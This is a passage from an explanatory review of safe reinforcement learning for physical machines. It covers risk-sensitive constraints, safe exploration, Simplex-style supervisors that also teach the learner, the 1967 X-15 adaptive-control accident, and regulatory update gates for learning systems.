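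| Average cost per shift | 1 | 1 |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of shifts | 1 | 100 |
| Share of shifts costing 100 or more | 0 | 0.1% |

Both robots meet a limit of 1 on the average cost. A risk-sensitive constraint can distinguish them because it is based on the worst outcomes. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the example of medical treatment, where a policy can have few adverse events on average and still occasionally do severe harm.

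The most common measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average cost of the worst cases. For a cost C and a level α, such as 0.99 for the worst 1 per cent,

CVaR = min over u of { u + E[max(C − u, 0)]/(1 − α) }.

E is the expected value. The u that gives the minimum is the cost that separates the worst cases from the rest. For the robot that crashes, u is 0, and the formula gives the average cost divided by 0.01, which is 100. A limit of 5 on CVaR would rule out this robot but not the other.

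Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, developed algorithms for this constraint and for a chance constraint, which caps the probability that the cost reaches a given level. A chance constraint suits a clearly defined failure such as a collision, but it does not limit how far the cost exceeds that level. For both constraints they proved that learning converges to a locally optimal policy, meaning the best among similar policies, so this result too is about the end of training.

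Rare events are also hard to learn from. An estimate of the worst 1 per cent uses only one episode in a hundred. If a robot crashes on average once in 1,000 shifts, there is a 61 per cent chance that its first 500 shifts contain no crash, and the estimated CVaR would then be zero. Penalising warning signs helps only if near misses come before crashes, and the second robot in the table has no near misses.

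He and colleagues compared several kinds of constraint on a robot in ten navigation scenarios. With their own CVaR method, the robot collided in 1.7 per cent of runs. With RCPO, which limits only the average cost, it collided in 4 per cent, and with two older CVaR methods it collided in 12 and 24 per cent. Constraining CVaR was therefore not enough by itself to make a method safer. RCPO had a lower average cost than the new method, but the results varied too much to rank the two with confidence.

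A good CVaR in training also does not show how a policy will respond to faulty sensor readings. After training, He and colleagues calculated every action the network could produce if its readings were wrong by up to a set amount. In 99.1 per cent of the states they checked, all these actions stayed within the safety margins. The calculation applies only to the finished network, so engineers would have to repeat it after every update.

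Other researchers apply the limit in every state, so that a robot cannot offset a near miss at one corner with good behaviour elsewhere. Each state then needs its own penalty weight, which a neural network can supply. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that using such a network worsens the swings in these weights. The network can also spread a hazard's high weight to the safe area around it, so a robot might avoid safe floor beside a stairwell. The paper reduces the swings by making the penalty respond immediately to a violation.

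All of these constraints act through the score, so a trained policy can still break them. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares a Lagrangian penalty with a supervisor that overrides the learner whenever it predicts a violation. The supervisor's violation rate was zero by construction. With the penalty, the violation rate for a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) was 35 per cent under the best policy saved during training and 59 per cent under the final one. In another task, balancing a pole on a cart, the best policy had almost no violations, but many of the final policy's episodes ended early in failure, which the average-cost signal did not reflect.

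### Exploring only where the evidence is good

The methods described so far let the learner try a policy and then correct the score, whereas safe exploration methods restrict which policies it may try. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used one of these methods, SafeOpt, to tune a real drone in flight.

Their controller chose how far to tilt the drone from its position error and its velocity, each multiplied by an adjustable number called a gain. Badly chosen gains make the drone unstable. For each pair of gains, a, they measured the performance J(a) as the drone moved one metre sideways, and they defined a pair as safe if J(a) was at least a threshold, J_min. The learner knew one safe but clumsy pair at the start. SafeOpt then repeated these steps:

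1. It fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the flights so far. For every pair of gains, the model gives a predicted performance μ and an uncertainty σ. The uncertainty is small near pairs that the drone has already flown and grows with distance from them.
2. It calculates a lower bound, μ − 2σ, and an upper bound, μ + 2σ, for each pair.
3. It counts a pair as safe only if the lower bound is at least J_min.
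4. Among the safe pairs, it picks out those that might be the best and those that might, if they fly well, show that further pairs are safe. A pair might be the best if its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound of any pair.
5. It flies the most uncertain of these pairs and adds the result to the data.

Suppose J_min is 0. A pair with a predicted performance of 5 and an uncertainty of 2 has a lower bound of 1, so the drone may fly it. A pair with a higher prediction of 8 but an uncertainty of 5 has a lower bound of −2, so the drone may not fly it until flights with similar gains have reduced the uncertainty.

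The drone had 10,000 pairs of gains to choose from, including some that would certainly have made it crash. Over 30 flights it found a pair that made it move quickly and smoothly, and it never flew a pair that scored below the threshold. An ordinary search method, which looks for information without regard to safety, would have begun with an unstable pair. But 30 flights are too few to show that the method is safe, because even if each had carried a 2 per cent risk of failure, there would have been a 55 per cent chance of seeing no failures. The case for SafeOpt therefore depends mostly on its assumptions.

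Its guarantee covers every trial during learning, but only with high probability. If a pair's lower bound is exactly at the threshold, the true performance has about a 2.3 per cent chance of being below it under the model. Over 30 such pairs with independent errors, the chance of at least one unsafe flight would be about 50 per cent. The risk is lower the further the bounds lie above the threshold, but exploration tends to select pairs near the edge of the safe set because they are the most uncertain.

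The bounds also depend on an assumption about how quickly performance changes with the gains. Berkenkamp and colleagues assumed that a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in a gain could make a large difference. If performance changes more sharply than the designer assumed, the bounds will be too narrow and the model may classify an unsafe pair as safe. A more cautious assumption requires more flights. The model also treats performance as a fixed function of the gains, so data from old flights become misleading when the rotors wear.

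SafeOpt defines safety indirectly, by treating a controller that performs badly as unsafe. This is a reasonable test for instability, which usually ruins performance within a few seconds. But a drone could score well and still pass too close to someone. Zhou and colleagues likewise object that without a model of the machine, Bayesian optimisation, the family of methods that includes SafeOpt, may still let the machine enter forbidden states. Berkenkamp and colleagues mention an extension that adds separate safety constraints.

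### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function gives a more direct definition. The function, V(x), works like a measure of energy. It is zero when the machine is at rest in a safe state and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step from every state where it is below some threshold, the machine can never leave the region below that threshold and will eventually come to rest. This region is part of what control engineers call the region of attraction.

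When the learner does not know exactly how the machine moves, it can check the worst case. Suppose x is the machine's distance from its rest position, V is x², and the learned model predicts that each step reduces x to 0.8x. At x = 1, where data are plentiful, the prediction may be wrong by 0.1, so the step leaves x at 0.9 at worst and V falls from 1 to at most 0.81. At x = 3, where data are scarce, the error may be 0.9. The step could then leave x at 3.3 and raise V from 9 to 10.89, so the learner is not yet allowed to explore that far. If more data reduce the possible error there to 0.3, x is at most 2.7 after the step, V falls to at most 7.29, and the region the learner may explore can grow.

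Zhou and colleagues describe work by Berkenkamp and others that follows this approach. The learner starts with a rough model of the machine, explores only inside the estimated region of attraction, and updates both the model and the policy as data come in. The guarantee holds with high probability throughout learning, as long as the model's error bounds are right. *Barrier Bayesian Linear Regression* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2022) takes a similar approach to barrier filters, correcting them during operation.

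Other researchers use Lyapunov functions to keep a learner within a cost limit while it trains. According to Stooke and colleagues, this gave mixed improvements over the Lagrangian method and took considerably more work to implement.

The approach scales poorly. Estimating the region by sampling states may become infeasible when a machine has many variables, and collecting enough data to bound the model's errors is also difficult. Zhou and colleagues therefore estimate the region from a simplified model, correct it as the machine learns, and accept some failures in the process.

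Staying inside the region also requires a corrective controller that takes over near the boundary, and SafeOpt cannot start without a controller already known to be safe. Methods that protect every step of learning therefore need something close to a supervisor's fallback. If a machine has no such fallback, its designers can use only penalties and constraints, whose guarantees mostly apply to the finished policy.

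## The view that the supervisor should also teach

If engineers have to build a fallback anyway, they can also use its interventions as training data. When a supervisor brakes the delivery robot at a blind corner, it can record where the robot was, what the learner proposed and why that was unsafe. On the combined view, the learner should train on this information, which a basic Simplex supervisor does not use.

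A designer can use an intervention to teach the learner, either by penalising the action the learner proposed or by having it learn from the fallback's action. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether learning from the fallback's actions works.

### The Neural Simplex Architecture

In the original Simplex design, the fallback kept control after a takeover until someone re-enabled the advanced controller, and nothing corrected the fault that had caused the takeover. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues instead made the advanced controller a neural network that trains while the fallback is in control and then gets control back.

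As in basic Simplex, the fallback takes over before the network can carry out an unrecoverable action, meaning one after which the fallback could no longer guarantee safety. The network keeps proposing actions, but they no longer reach the motors. For each proposed action, a training module simulates where it would have led, then gives a large penalty if the action was unrecoverable and the ordinary performance reward otherwise. The module adds the result to a pool of past examples and updates the network.

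The network gets control back only with some safety margin, to prevent rapid switching between it and the fallback. One option is to simulate the network for several steps and return control only when the simulation would not trigger another takeover. For a small simulated rover, Phan and colleagues used a simpler rule based on distance. The rover's top speed is 0.8 metres per second and it brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so its longest stopping distance is 0.2 metres. It must also stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, with another 0.01 metres for gaps between its sensors. At top speed, the fallback therefore takes over if the next step would leave less than 0.41 metres. It returns control at 0.81 metres, which allows for five more 0.1-second steps at top speed.

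The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs through a field of 12 obstacles. It was in control for a total of 70,974 steps, and the network received one update at each of those steps. Phan and colleagues then measured the effect by testing four versions of the network without a supervisor, from the same 1,000 starting positions.

| Updates in operation | Runs with an unrecoverable action | Runs that timed out | Runs that reached the target |
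|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Another 3 million steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, which concentrated on situations the rover met. But timeouts rose before they fell, and the average reward was lower after 20,000 updates than at the start. The obstacles were also in the same places in training and testing, so the results do not show how safe the network would be in a new field.

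Another simulation involved an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can make blood glucose dangerously low, and the controller cannot remove it, so the fallback turns off the pump. Phan and colleagues started with a deliberately undertrained network. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. On its own, the original network proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs, while the retrained network did so in none. Phan and colleagues report only 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 takeovers if the network trains at every step under the fallback. The fallback also does nothing about high glucose, which only the reward discourages.

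They used a third task, balancing a pendulum, to compare the two training methods. When the supervisor rejected a learner's action, some learners trained on the fallback's action, and others trained on their own rejected action with a penalty attached. After a million training steps, learners trained on the fallback's actions proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained with penalties never did. Learners trained on random safe actions in place of the rejected ones also failed in every run. This is probably because a learner trained only on safe actions gets no evidence that its own proposals were bad.

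### A student and a teacher

Sha, who developed Simplex, has since co-authored several designs that do train the learner on the fallback's actions. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) presented an early version, and *Runtime Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2025) revised it. Both papers call the learner the student and the fallback the teacher, and a coordinator switches between them.

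The student is a reinforcement learner that has trained in a simulator and keeps learning on the real machine. Its action is the sum of a learned part and a fixed part derived from a simple physical model. The teacher is a controller based on a more detailed physical model and is used only for safety. It updates its model from the latest sensor readings and computes a new control rule in 0.01 to 0.04 seconds.

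The coordinator summarises the machine's condition in one number:

V(s) = sᵀPs

Here s lists how far each measured quantity, such as position or speed, is from its target, and P is a matrix of weights. With a single quantity, V is a constant times the square of the distance from the target. V is 0 at the target and 1 at the edge of the safety envelope, a region inside the limits that the machine must never cross.

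### One takeover, step by step

Suppose the machine is a pole balanced on a moving cart. The trigger level and takeover length below are the settings Cao and colleagues used on a walking robot in 2024. The other numbers are illustrative.

1. The student pushes the cart too weakly, the pole leans, and V reaches 0.65. The coordinator gives control to the teacher, which has been running in parallel and has an action ready.
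2. The teacher chooses a temporary target closer to the centre of the envelope, for example at 30 per cent of the current distance.
3. At each step, the teacher reduces a squared measure of the distance to this target, E, to at most β times its previous value. If E starts at 0.35 and β is 0.8, E is at most 0.35 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.038 after ten steps.
4. The training data record the teacher's action instead of the student's. If the fixed part of the student's action is 5 newtons and the teacher pushes with 12, the record gives 7 newtons as the correct value for the learned part.
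5. After ten steps, the student gets control back.

The designer calculates the length of the takeover, τ, from the tracking error that is small enough for a safe return, δ:

τ ≥ ln(δ/E₀)/ln β

E₀ is the initial error. With δ = 0.04, the formula gives 9.7, which rounds up to ten steps. The switching rule counts these steps but does not recheck the error at the end, so if the teacher's model is wrong, the student may regain control before the machine has recovered.

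In the 2025 version, the coordinator waits until V passes 1, and the training data also include a new reward for the corrected action. The safety part of this reward is V(s) − V(s′), so the student is rewarded for moving towards the centre. This is close to the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues, with −V as the potential. If the discount factor is γ, the safety part equals a potential-based term minus (1 − γ)V(s′), a small penalty for every step spent away from the centre. This penalty can change which policy is best, which pure shaping cannot do.

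### What the experiments found

Both versions were meant to provide what Cao and colleagues call lifetime safety, in which the machine stays within its limits at every stage of learning, even if the student never learns the task. They first tested this on a simulated cart and pole with friction outside the range of the student's earlier training. They started the system from three positions, using students that had then trained on the new conditions for only two to five episodes. The system always stayed inside the envelope with the teacher, but left it under both the simulator-trained policy and a student that kept learning without a teacher.

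In 2025, Cao and colleagues compared five designs from two starting positions, adding random disturbances to the student's actions. Two designs were learners with safety-shaped rewards, two were the same learners with a Simplex supervisor, and the fifth was the Runtime Learning Machine. Only the Runtime Learning Machine stayed within the limits. The researchers also switched off the teacher and ran the student from ten random positions to see what it had learned. After five episodes, the student stayed within the safe limits, and after 20 it stayed inside the smaller envelope. The teacher rarely had to act after about 15 episodes.

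Cao and colleagues obtained the supervised learners in their comparison by switching off both the teacher's continually updated model and the corrections to the training data, so the difference in safety could come from the model alone. In a separate test of the corrections alone, the student earned more reward and learned more steadily with them. The network in Neural Simplex does not train on its fallback's actions, but it does learn from takeovers, although Cao and colleagues treat it as unable to learn from the fallback.

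The student practised in simulation at 0.6 metres per second, then had to walk at 0.35 on a real four-legged robot. Without the teacher, the simulator-trained policy broke the robot's limits on body height or speed, whether or not it kept learning. With the teacher, the robot stayed within them from the first 15-second episode. After 20 episodes, or five minutes of walking, the student could walk safely on its own. The robot and its teacher also coped with kicks, a side push, a computing fault and a load of about 4 pounds dropped on the robot's back. The evidence is mostly individual recordings and videos, so it can show that the design works in those conditions but not how often it fails.

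*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025), a later design by three of the same researchers, stores the teacher's actions in one memory and the student's in another, because dangerous moments are rare and random sampling from a single memory might select too few of them. The closer the machine is to its limits, the more of each training batch comes from the teacher. With a batch of five and the simplest settings, the number of teacher examples is 5V rounded up, where V measures how close the machine is to its limits. The batch therefore has one teacher example when V is 0.2, three when V is 0.5 and five when V is 1.

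After 4,500 training episodes, they compared this design with others on a simulated robot that had to cross uneven, icy ground and avoid obstacles.

| Design | Result | Waypoints reached | Travel time (s) | Energy (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner with a Lyapunov-like reward | Fell | 0 | – | – |
| Learner with a physics-based reward | Collided | 1 | – | – |
| Runtime assurance | Fell | 2 | – | – |
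| Neural Simplex | Collided | 2 | – | – |
| Teacher alone | Finished | 4 | 55.5 | 26,818 |
| Student and teacher | Finished | 4 | 45.3 | 21,742 |

The teacher alone was also safe. Adding the student improved performance, cutting both time and energy by nearly a fifth. The two designs with ordinary supervisors failed even though they had fallbacks. Their failure supports the argument of Mao and colleagues that a fallback with a fixed model becomes unreliable when conditions change too much, but it provides little evidence about the value of teaching.

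These results seem to conflict with the pendulum experiment, where training on the fallback's actions failed completely. In the 2024 and 2025 designs, the students started with a policy from a simulator, a physical model supplied part of their action, and their reward measured progress towards safety. Any of these differences might explain the better result, but the simulator policy is a less likely explanation because the student in *Real-DRL* can learn from scratch. A direct comparison would require training the same student on the teacher's actions alone, on penalties for its own rejected actions alone, and on both.

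### Repairing the policy and its certificate

Some machines have no teacher because engineers lack a usable physical model. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) instead uses a monitor to find training examples. The method trains a second neural network alongside the policy as a certificate, a function intended to prove that the policy is safe.

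For collision avoidance, the certificate is a barrier function, B, which plays the same part as h in minimal correction. Wherever B is not negative, it must satisfy a continuous-time version of the barrier condition:

dB/dt + B ≥ 0

Training only encourages the network to meet this and the other conditions for a barrier function, so it may break them in some states.

The monitor checks the conditions as the machine moves. Suppose B falls from 4 to 3.5 in a tenth of a second. Its rate of change is −5 per second, and −5 + 4 is negative, so the monitor flags the state before anything has gone wrong. Another version estimates the time left before a violation and warns if it is too short. The flagged states become training data for both networks, and the cycle repeats until the monitor finds no more violations. Yu and colleagues report that this made learned policies safer on two control tasks.

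The paper acknowledges that its method cannot guarantee safety when the machine's dynamics are unknown. The monitor checks only the states that the machine visits, and no fallback takes over after a warning. The method is therefore better suited to a simulator or a protected test site than to a robot among patients, unless it is combined with a supervisor.

### What teaching adds

In the rover experiment, retraining would have made accidents about 12 times rarer if the supervisor had handled the remaining cases equally well. Teaching also makes a supervised machine more useful. The learner can resume its task after a takeover, and the designer can keep the fallback simple because it need not do the task well. A learner that can stay safe alone may also protect the machine for a while if the supervisor breaks down, although a learner can instead come to rely on corrections. Other designs let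 the learner ask a mentor for help before it makes a mistake.

### When the errors are no longer independent

Two safeguards protect a machine best when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the learner proposes a dangerous action in 1 per cent of situations and the supervisor would miss the danger in 1 per cent. If these failures are independent, both occur in one situation in 10,000. If the learner fails in half of the situations where the supervisor fails, both fail in one situation in 200, 50 times as often.

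Teaching can pass the supervisor's errors on to the learner. In Neural Simplex, the same test that triggers a takeover also decides which actions are penalised in training. If the test overestimates the wheels' grip, the supervisor will let a rover drive too fast towards an obstacle, and the training module may reward the learner for that speed. Before retraining, the learner might have avoided the mistake by chance.

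The connection is closer still in the repair method, because the certificate the monitor uses to judge the policy changes with the policy. When the monitor stops finding violations, the policy and certificate networks agree in the states visited, but both may still be wrong elsewhere. Engineers could reduce this risk by testing the repaired policy on data that neither network was trained on.

The designers of the student and teacher have a strong reply, which is that teaching goes only one way, from the teacher to the student. The teacher's guarantee comes from a physical model and a proof that holds however badly the student behaves. The teacher does use the student's safety envelope, but engineers calculate that envelope from the physical model in advance, so later training does not change it. An earlier version of *Runtime Learning Machine* adds that suitable models already exist for many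 machines, including four-legged robots, drones and cars.

This reply rules out one way the student's errors could reach the teacher, but the two can still fail for the same reason. Both use the same sensors. The fixed part of the student's action and the shape of its reward also come from physical models, so a wrong assumption about friction could affect both. The teacher's proof assumes that the gap between its model and the real machine stays within a known bound and, in the 2025 version, that the sensors and computers work correctly.

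Mao and colleagues accept that the bound may not hold in extreme conditions such as a snow squall, so they add a mechanism that estimates the gap during operation and adjusts the teacher's actions to compensate. This could keep the teacher useful in conditions its designers did not foresee. But the teacher then depends on an estimate made from the same sensor readings the student uses, and engineers must also show that the adjustment is safe.

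## The view that no change should take effect until it has been checked

Under the views described so far, the component can change while it is in use. On the most cautious view, engineers should freeze it and let changes take effect only after they have been checked at an update gate. An early example of the danger is a fatal accident in 1967, in which a self-adjusting flight controller helped to destroy an aircraft after dozens of successful flights.

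### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew between 1959 and 1968, at up to 6.7 times the speed of sound and to heights above 350,000 feet. Its tail surfaces turned it sharply in dense air but had almost no effect near the edge of space. One of the three aircraft carried the MH-96, a controller that adjusted itself to this change in the tail surfaces' effect.

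The adaptation was simple. The controller compared how fast the aircraft was rotating with how fast the pilot had told it to rotate, and moved the tail surfaces in proportion to the error. With a gain of 0.5, for example, an error of 2 degrees per second moved them by 1 degree. Only the gain changed in flight, separately for pitch, roll and yaw. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller raised the gain until the system began to oscillate at the verge of instability, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation small. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the signal that drove these changes as

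y = |filtered control output| − k

The filter passes only frequencies where instability is likely to appear, and k is the largest acceptable oscillation. The gain rose when y was negative and fell when y was positive.

This rule worked well on most of the controller's 65 flights. Designers did not need to know the aerodynamics accurately in advance, and the controller kept working well when engineers changed the shape of the aircraft. NASA judged it better than the fixed-gain system in the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere, because it damped the aircraft's swings earlier during re-entry.

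But the rule relied on one sign of danger, which other things could imitate or hide. Turbulence, electrical noise or a busy pilot could look like instability, so the controller lowered the gain when the aircraft needed it. Worse, a large command could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, and the gain then rose beyond the safe value. The control surfaces began to swing as fast as their actuators could move them, and the oscillation sustained itself. Because the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, one could use all the available movement and leave the pilot unable to control the other. NASA describes two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll for this reason.

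In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the last flight, on 15 November 1967. One minute after launch, an electric motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on, and the pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported that he had lost his pitch and roll dampers. Ground controllers kept telling him that he looked good, although their data had become erratic. The aircraft drifted off its heading. Adams took manual control of the small rockets that steered it in thin air, but he seems to have misread a two-mode display and forgotten to disengage the adaptive controller.

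The aircraft went into a spin and came out of it after three turns, upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds later, the controller began driving the tail surfaces back and forth to their limits. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the crash the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the adaptive controller's oscillations. They also conclude that the pilot, Adams, would probably have prevented the oscillations by disengaging the controller, and that ground controllers could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it. The trouble began with an onboard experiment. Managers had not required tests of it under flight conditions because they did not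 consider it critical to flight.

Dydek and colleagues used a simulation to reach a different conclusion. They represented the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. With the old controller, the simulated aircraft drifted 15 degrees off its heading and entered a spin from which it could not recover. A modern adaptive controller, designed with a stability proof, completed the flight despite the same fault. They claim that every X-15 flight would have landed safely with such a controller, but the simulation cannot support that claim because the 80 per cent loss was their assumption, the new controller's design allowed for that kind of fault, and the simulation did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin.

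Engineers kept working on adaptive control after the accident. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* says that the adaptive controller planned for the Space Launch System, the agency's large rocket, borrows concepts from the X-15's.

The accident does show why testing a rule for making changes is harder than testing a fixed setting. The designers had limited the gain to a range, and each value suited some stage of a flight, but a high gain became dangerous when the aircraft entered dense air with the gain still high. To test the controller fully, engineers would have had to check combinations of gain, flight condition and pilot input, including inputs that hid the warning sign. The experiment also supports the cautious view because, although it involved no learning, it was a change that nobody had checked.

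### What engineers gain from a fixed version

Suppose a hospital has 200 delivery robots, all running version 14 of the driving software. Engineers can tell which software was in control during any accident and reproduce its decision in the laboratory. If they find a fault, they know that every robot has it, and they can go back to version 13. If each robot learns separately, there may soon be 200 different policies, and engineers who find a fault in one can infer much less about the others.

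A fixed version also lets evidence accumulate. If a machine has run for n days without an accident, and the days are independent, its accident rate is below about 3/n per day with 95 per cent confidence. After 30 days, the 200 robots have completed 6,000 robot-days on version 14, so if they have had no accidents, the upper limit is about one accident in 2,000 robot-days. If the whole fleet changes to a new policy every night, each policy has only 200 robot-days behind it, and the limit is about one in 67. If the robots learn separately every night, each policy has only one robot-day of evidence.

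To reuse evidence from an earlier version, engineers have to show that the update changed little that matters. They may also have to retest the supervisor with the new learner, because tests with the old learner may no longer apply.

A system can be certified before it has finished learning. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) describes a proposal for "dynamic certification", in which engineers repeatedly test a system and revise the list of uses and settings in which it may operate. A hospital robot that learns might start in empty corridors and be allowed into wards later. The robot can still change within those limits, so dynamic certification protects people only if such changes cannot make it dangerous in a place already on the list.

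### What regulators allow

Aviation is the strictest of the three fields considered here. The existing standard for airborne software, DO-178C, covers only conventional programs. He and Schumann's *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* lists objectives for machine learning from guidance that EASA published in 2021. An applicant should provide evidence that the training process is reproducible, evaluate the trained model on a test data set, and document the result of training, which is never final for a network that never stops training.

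EASA's later *Concept Paper* leaves out online learning. It is guidance and does not itself prohibit anything, but a manufacturer that wants to certify a learning component has no agreed way to do so. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard for airborne AI, with a first edition planned around models trained offline. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe that standard as still in development. They interpret the aviation documents as requiring a learned component to have an independently designed monitor, hard limits on its actions and continued human oversight. Their company sells a system built on that pattern, so they have an interest in this interpretation, although it agrees with the runtime assurance described earlier.

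American medical regulators allow more. A manufacturer that makes a significant change to an authorised device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the agency approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The statute is binding. The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, which it finalised in December 2024, contains recommendations and divides a plan into three parts:

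- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, and whether they will be automatic or manual and the same on every device.
- The modification protocol sets out the data, retraining methods, tests and acceptance criteria for each change, and how the manufacturer will release it.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

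For example, the manufacturer of a program that detects irregular heartbeats might plan to retrain it for a new sensor and release the new version only if it finds at least 95 per cent of the abnormal rhythms in a reserved set of recordings, with no more false alarms than before. The FDA would review that test once, in advance. Under the plan, the manufacturer could not release a version that found 93 per cent, or extend the program to detect a different disease.

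The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, a category that includes many safety components and certain uses in areas such as employment and education. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, and to take measures against any loops that remain. For example, a robot that wrongly avoids one corridor collects no data there that could correct the mistake.

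The AI Act is binding law, but these duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed their start from August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices.

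The American and European rules both depend on how precisely a manufacturer can describe future changes. A manufacturer can easily describe a new sensor and a numerical test, but it cannot list beforehand the changes in a robot that may learn any way of driving that increases its reward. The manufacturer could specify only limits on the outcome, and would then need a test that reliably detects when the robot has exceeded them.

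### Gates that need no person

A gate can run automatically. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, designed one for the US Navy, which wants software to track activity on the decks of ships from camera images. Each image classifier has a stable set of weights and another set that keeps training. The new weights replace the stable ones only under three conditions:

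1. A human supervisor approves the change, unless the operators have switched off this requirement.
2. The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
3. The stable weights no longer meet those standards, or they perform worse than the new ones and the operators have chosen to maximise performance.

Under the default in the third condition, the system keeps its current weights until they stop meeting the standards, even if a better version is available. This means fewer changes, and so fewer chances for a bad one to pass the check.

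The second condition is the weak point because images that arrive in operation have no labels, so the system cannot measure its accuracy on them. Goodman and colleagues instead use measures of confidence, along with a labelled test set that can show whether the classifier has forgotten earlier skills. Confidence rose and fell with accuracy in their experiments, but these used small images of rotated digits, and each retraining result is an average of three runs. The experiments examined monitoring and retraining but did not establish how often the three conditions would stop a harmful update.

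A mathematical proof can replace some of this testing if the machine is simple enough. In *Stable adaptive control with online learning* (2004), Andrew Ng and H. Jin Kim proposed a monitor that examines each controller a learning algorithm suggests and rejects those that would make the system unstable. They proved that a linear system monitored this way remains stable whichever learning algorithm is used.

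In a linear system, the next state is a fixed matrix times the current state, plus another fixed matrix times the control action. If the action is also proportional to the state, one matrix D describes the machine and controller together:

next state = D × current state

A controller is stable if repeated multiplication by D shrinks every state towards zero, where zero is the desired condition. A gate might therefore test each proposed controller for this property. That is not enough, as two small matrices show:

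D₁ = [0.5, 2; 0, 0.5] and D₂ = [0.5, 0; 2, 0.5]

The semicolon separates the rows. Either controller, if left in place, brings the machine to rest, so each would pass a separate test. Suppose the learner instead alternates between them, starting from the state (1, 0). D₂ moves the machine to (0.5, 2), and D₁ then moves it to (4.25, 1). If the alternation continues, the distance from zero grows by a factor of about 4.5 every two steps, and the machine goes out of control.

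The gate has to check the sequence of changes. One simple method is to calculate how many steps a new controller needs to shrink any state to at most half its original size, and to reject further changes until that many steps have passed. For D₁ and D₂, the number is six. The state then at least halves between one change and the next, however the learner chooses its proposals, and over many changes it shrinks towards zero. If small disturbances continue, the state stays within a bound. The gate also needs limits on the waiting time and on how far the state may grow during it. The proof uses only properties of the controllers that passed the gate, so nobody has to analyse the learning algorithm.

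This kind of guarantee has two large gaps. First, a stable machine can still hit something. Under D₁, the state can double in size before it begins to shrink, which could take a robot into a wall before it comes to rest. Second, the guarantee covers only machines that are linear, or close to it, and requires a good enough description of them to predict the effect of each proposal. The X-15's tail surfaces could move only so far and so fast, and NASA blamed the aircraft's divergent motions on electrical saturation and mechanical nonlinearities, both of which a linear calculation leaves out.

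### The cost of waiting

Goodman and colleagues measured how far a frozen classifier's accuracy falls when the images change. They trained it on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees. It identified every digit rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22 per cent of those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. In one set of trials, which they describe as slowly changing, retraining the classifier and replacing its weights kept it useful well beyond its original range, but in another, with quickly changing images, retraining made no significant difference. Even an adaptive system can fall behind, and a slow check before each update makes that more likely.

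The X-15 had the same problem on a shorter timescale. During re-entry, its control surfaces went from almost useless to powerful within minutes, which left no time for a person to approve each new gain. A reasonable alternative would have been a fixed table that set the gain according to measured air pressure and speed, which designers could have tested in full before the flight. But engineers would have needed accurate aerodynamic data to write the table and reliable air measurements to use it, and the adaptive controller was meant to remove the need for both. The fixed-gain aircraft were also hazardous, because their swings often lasted until the air thickened and the deceleration increased sharply. A pilot who tried to correct the swings by hand at that point could easily make them worse.

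Delay also has a cost when the waiting update would prevent accidents. Suppose there is a probability q that an update is harmful. If released, a harmful update causes b extra accidents a day for D days, until someone withdraws it. The gate catches a share c of harmful updates but delays every update by T days, and a good update would prevent g accidents a day. The gate reduces the expected number of accidents only if

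q × c × b × D > (1 − q) × g × T.

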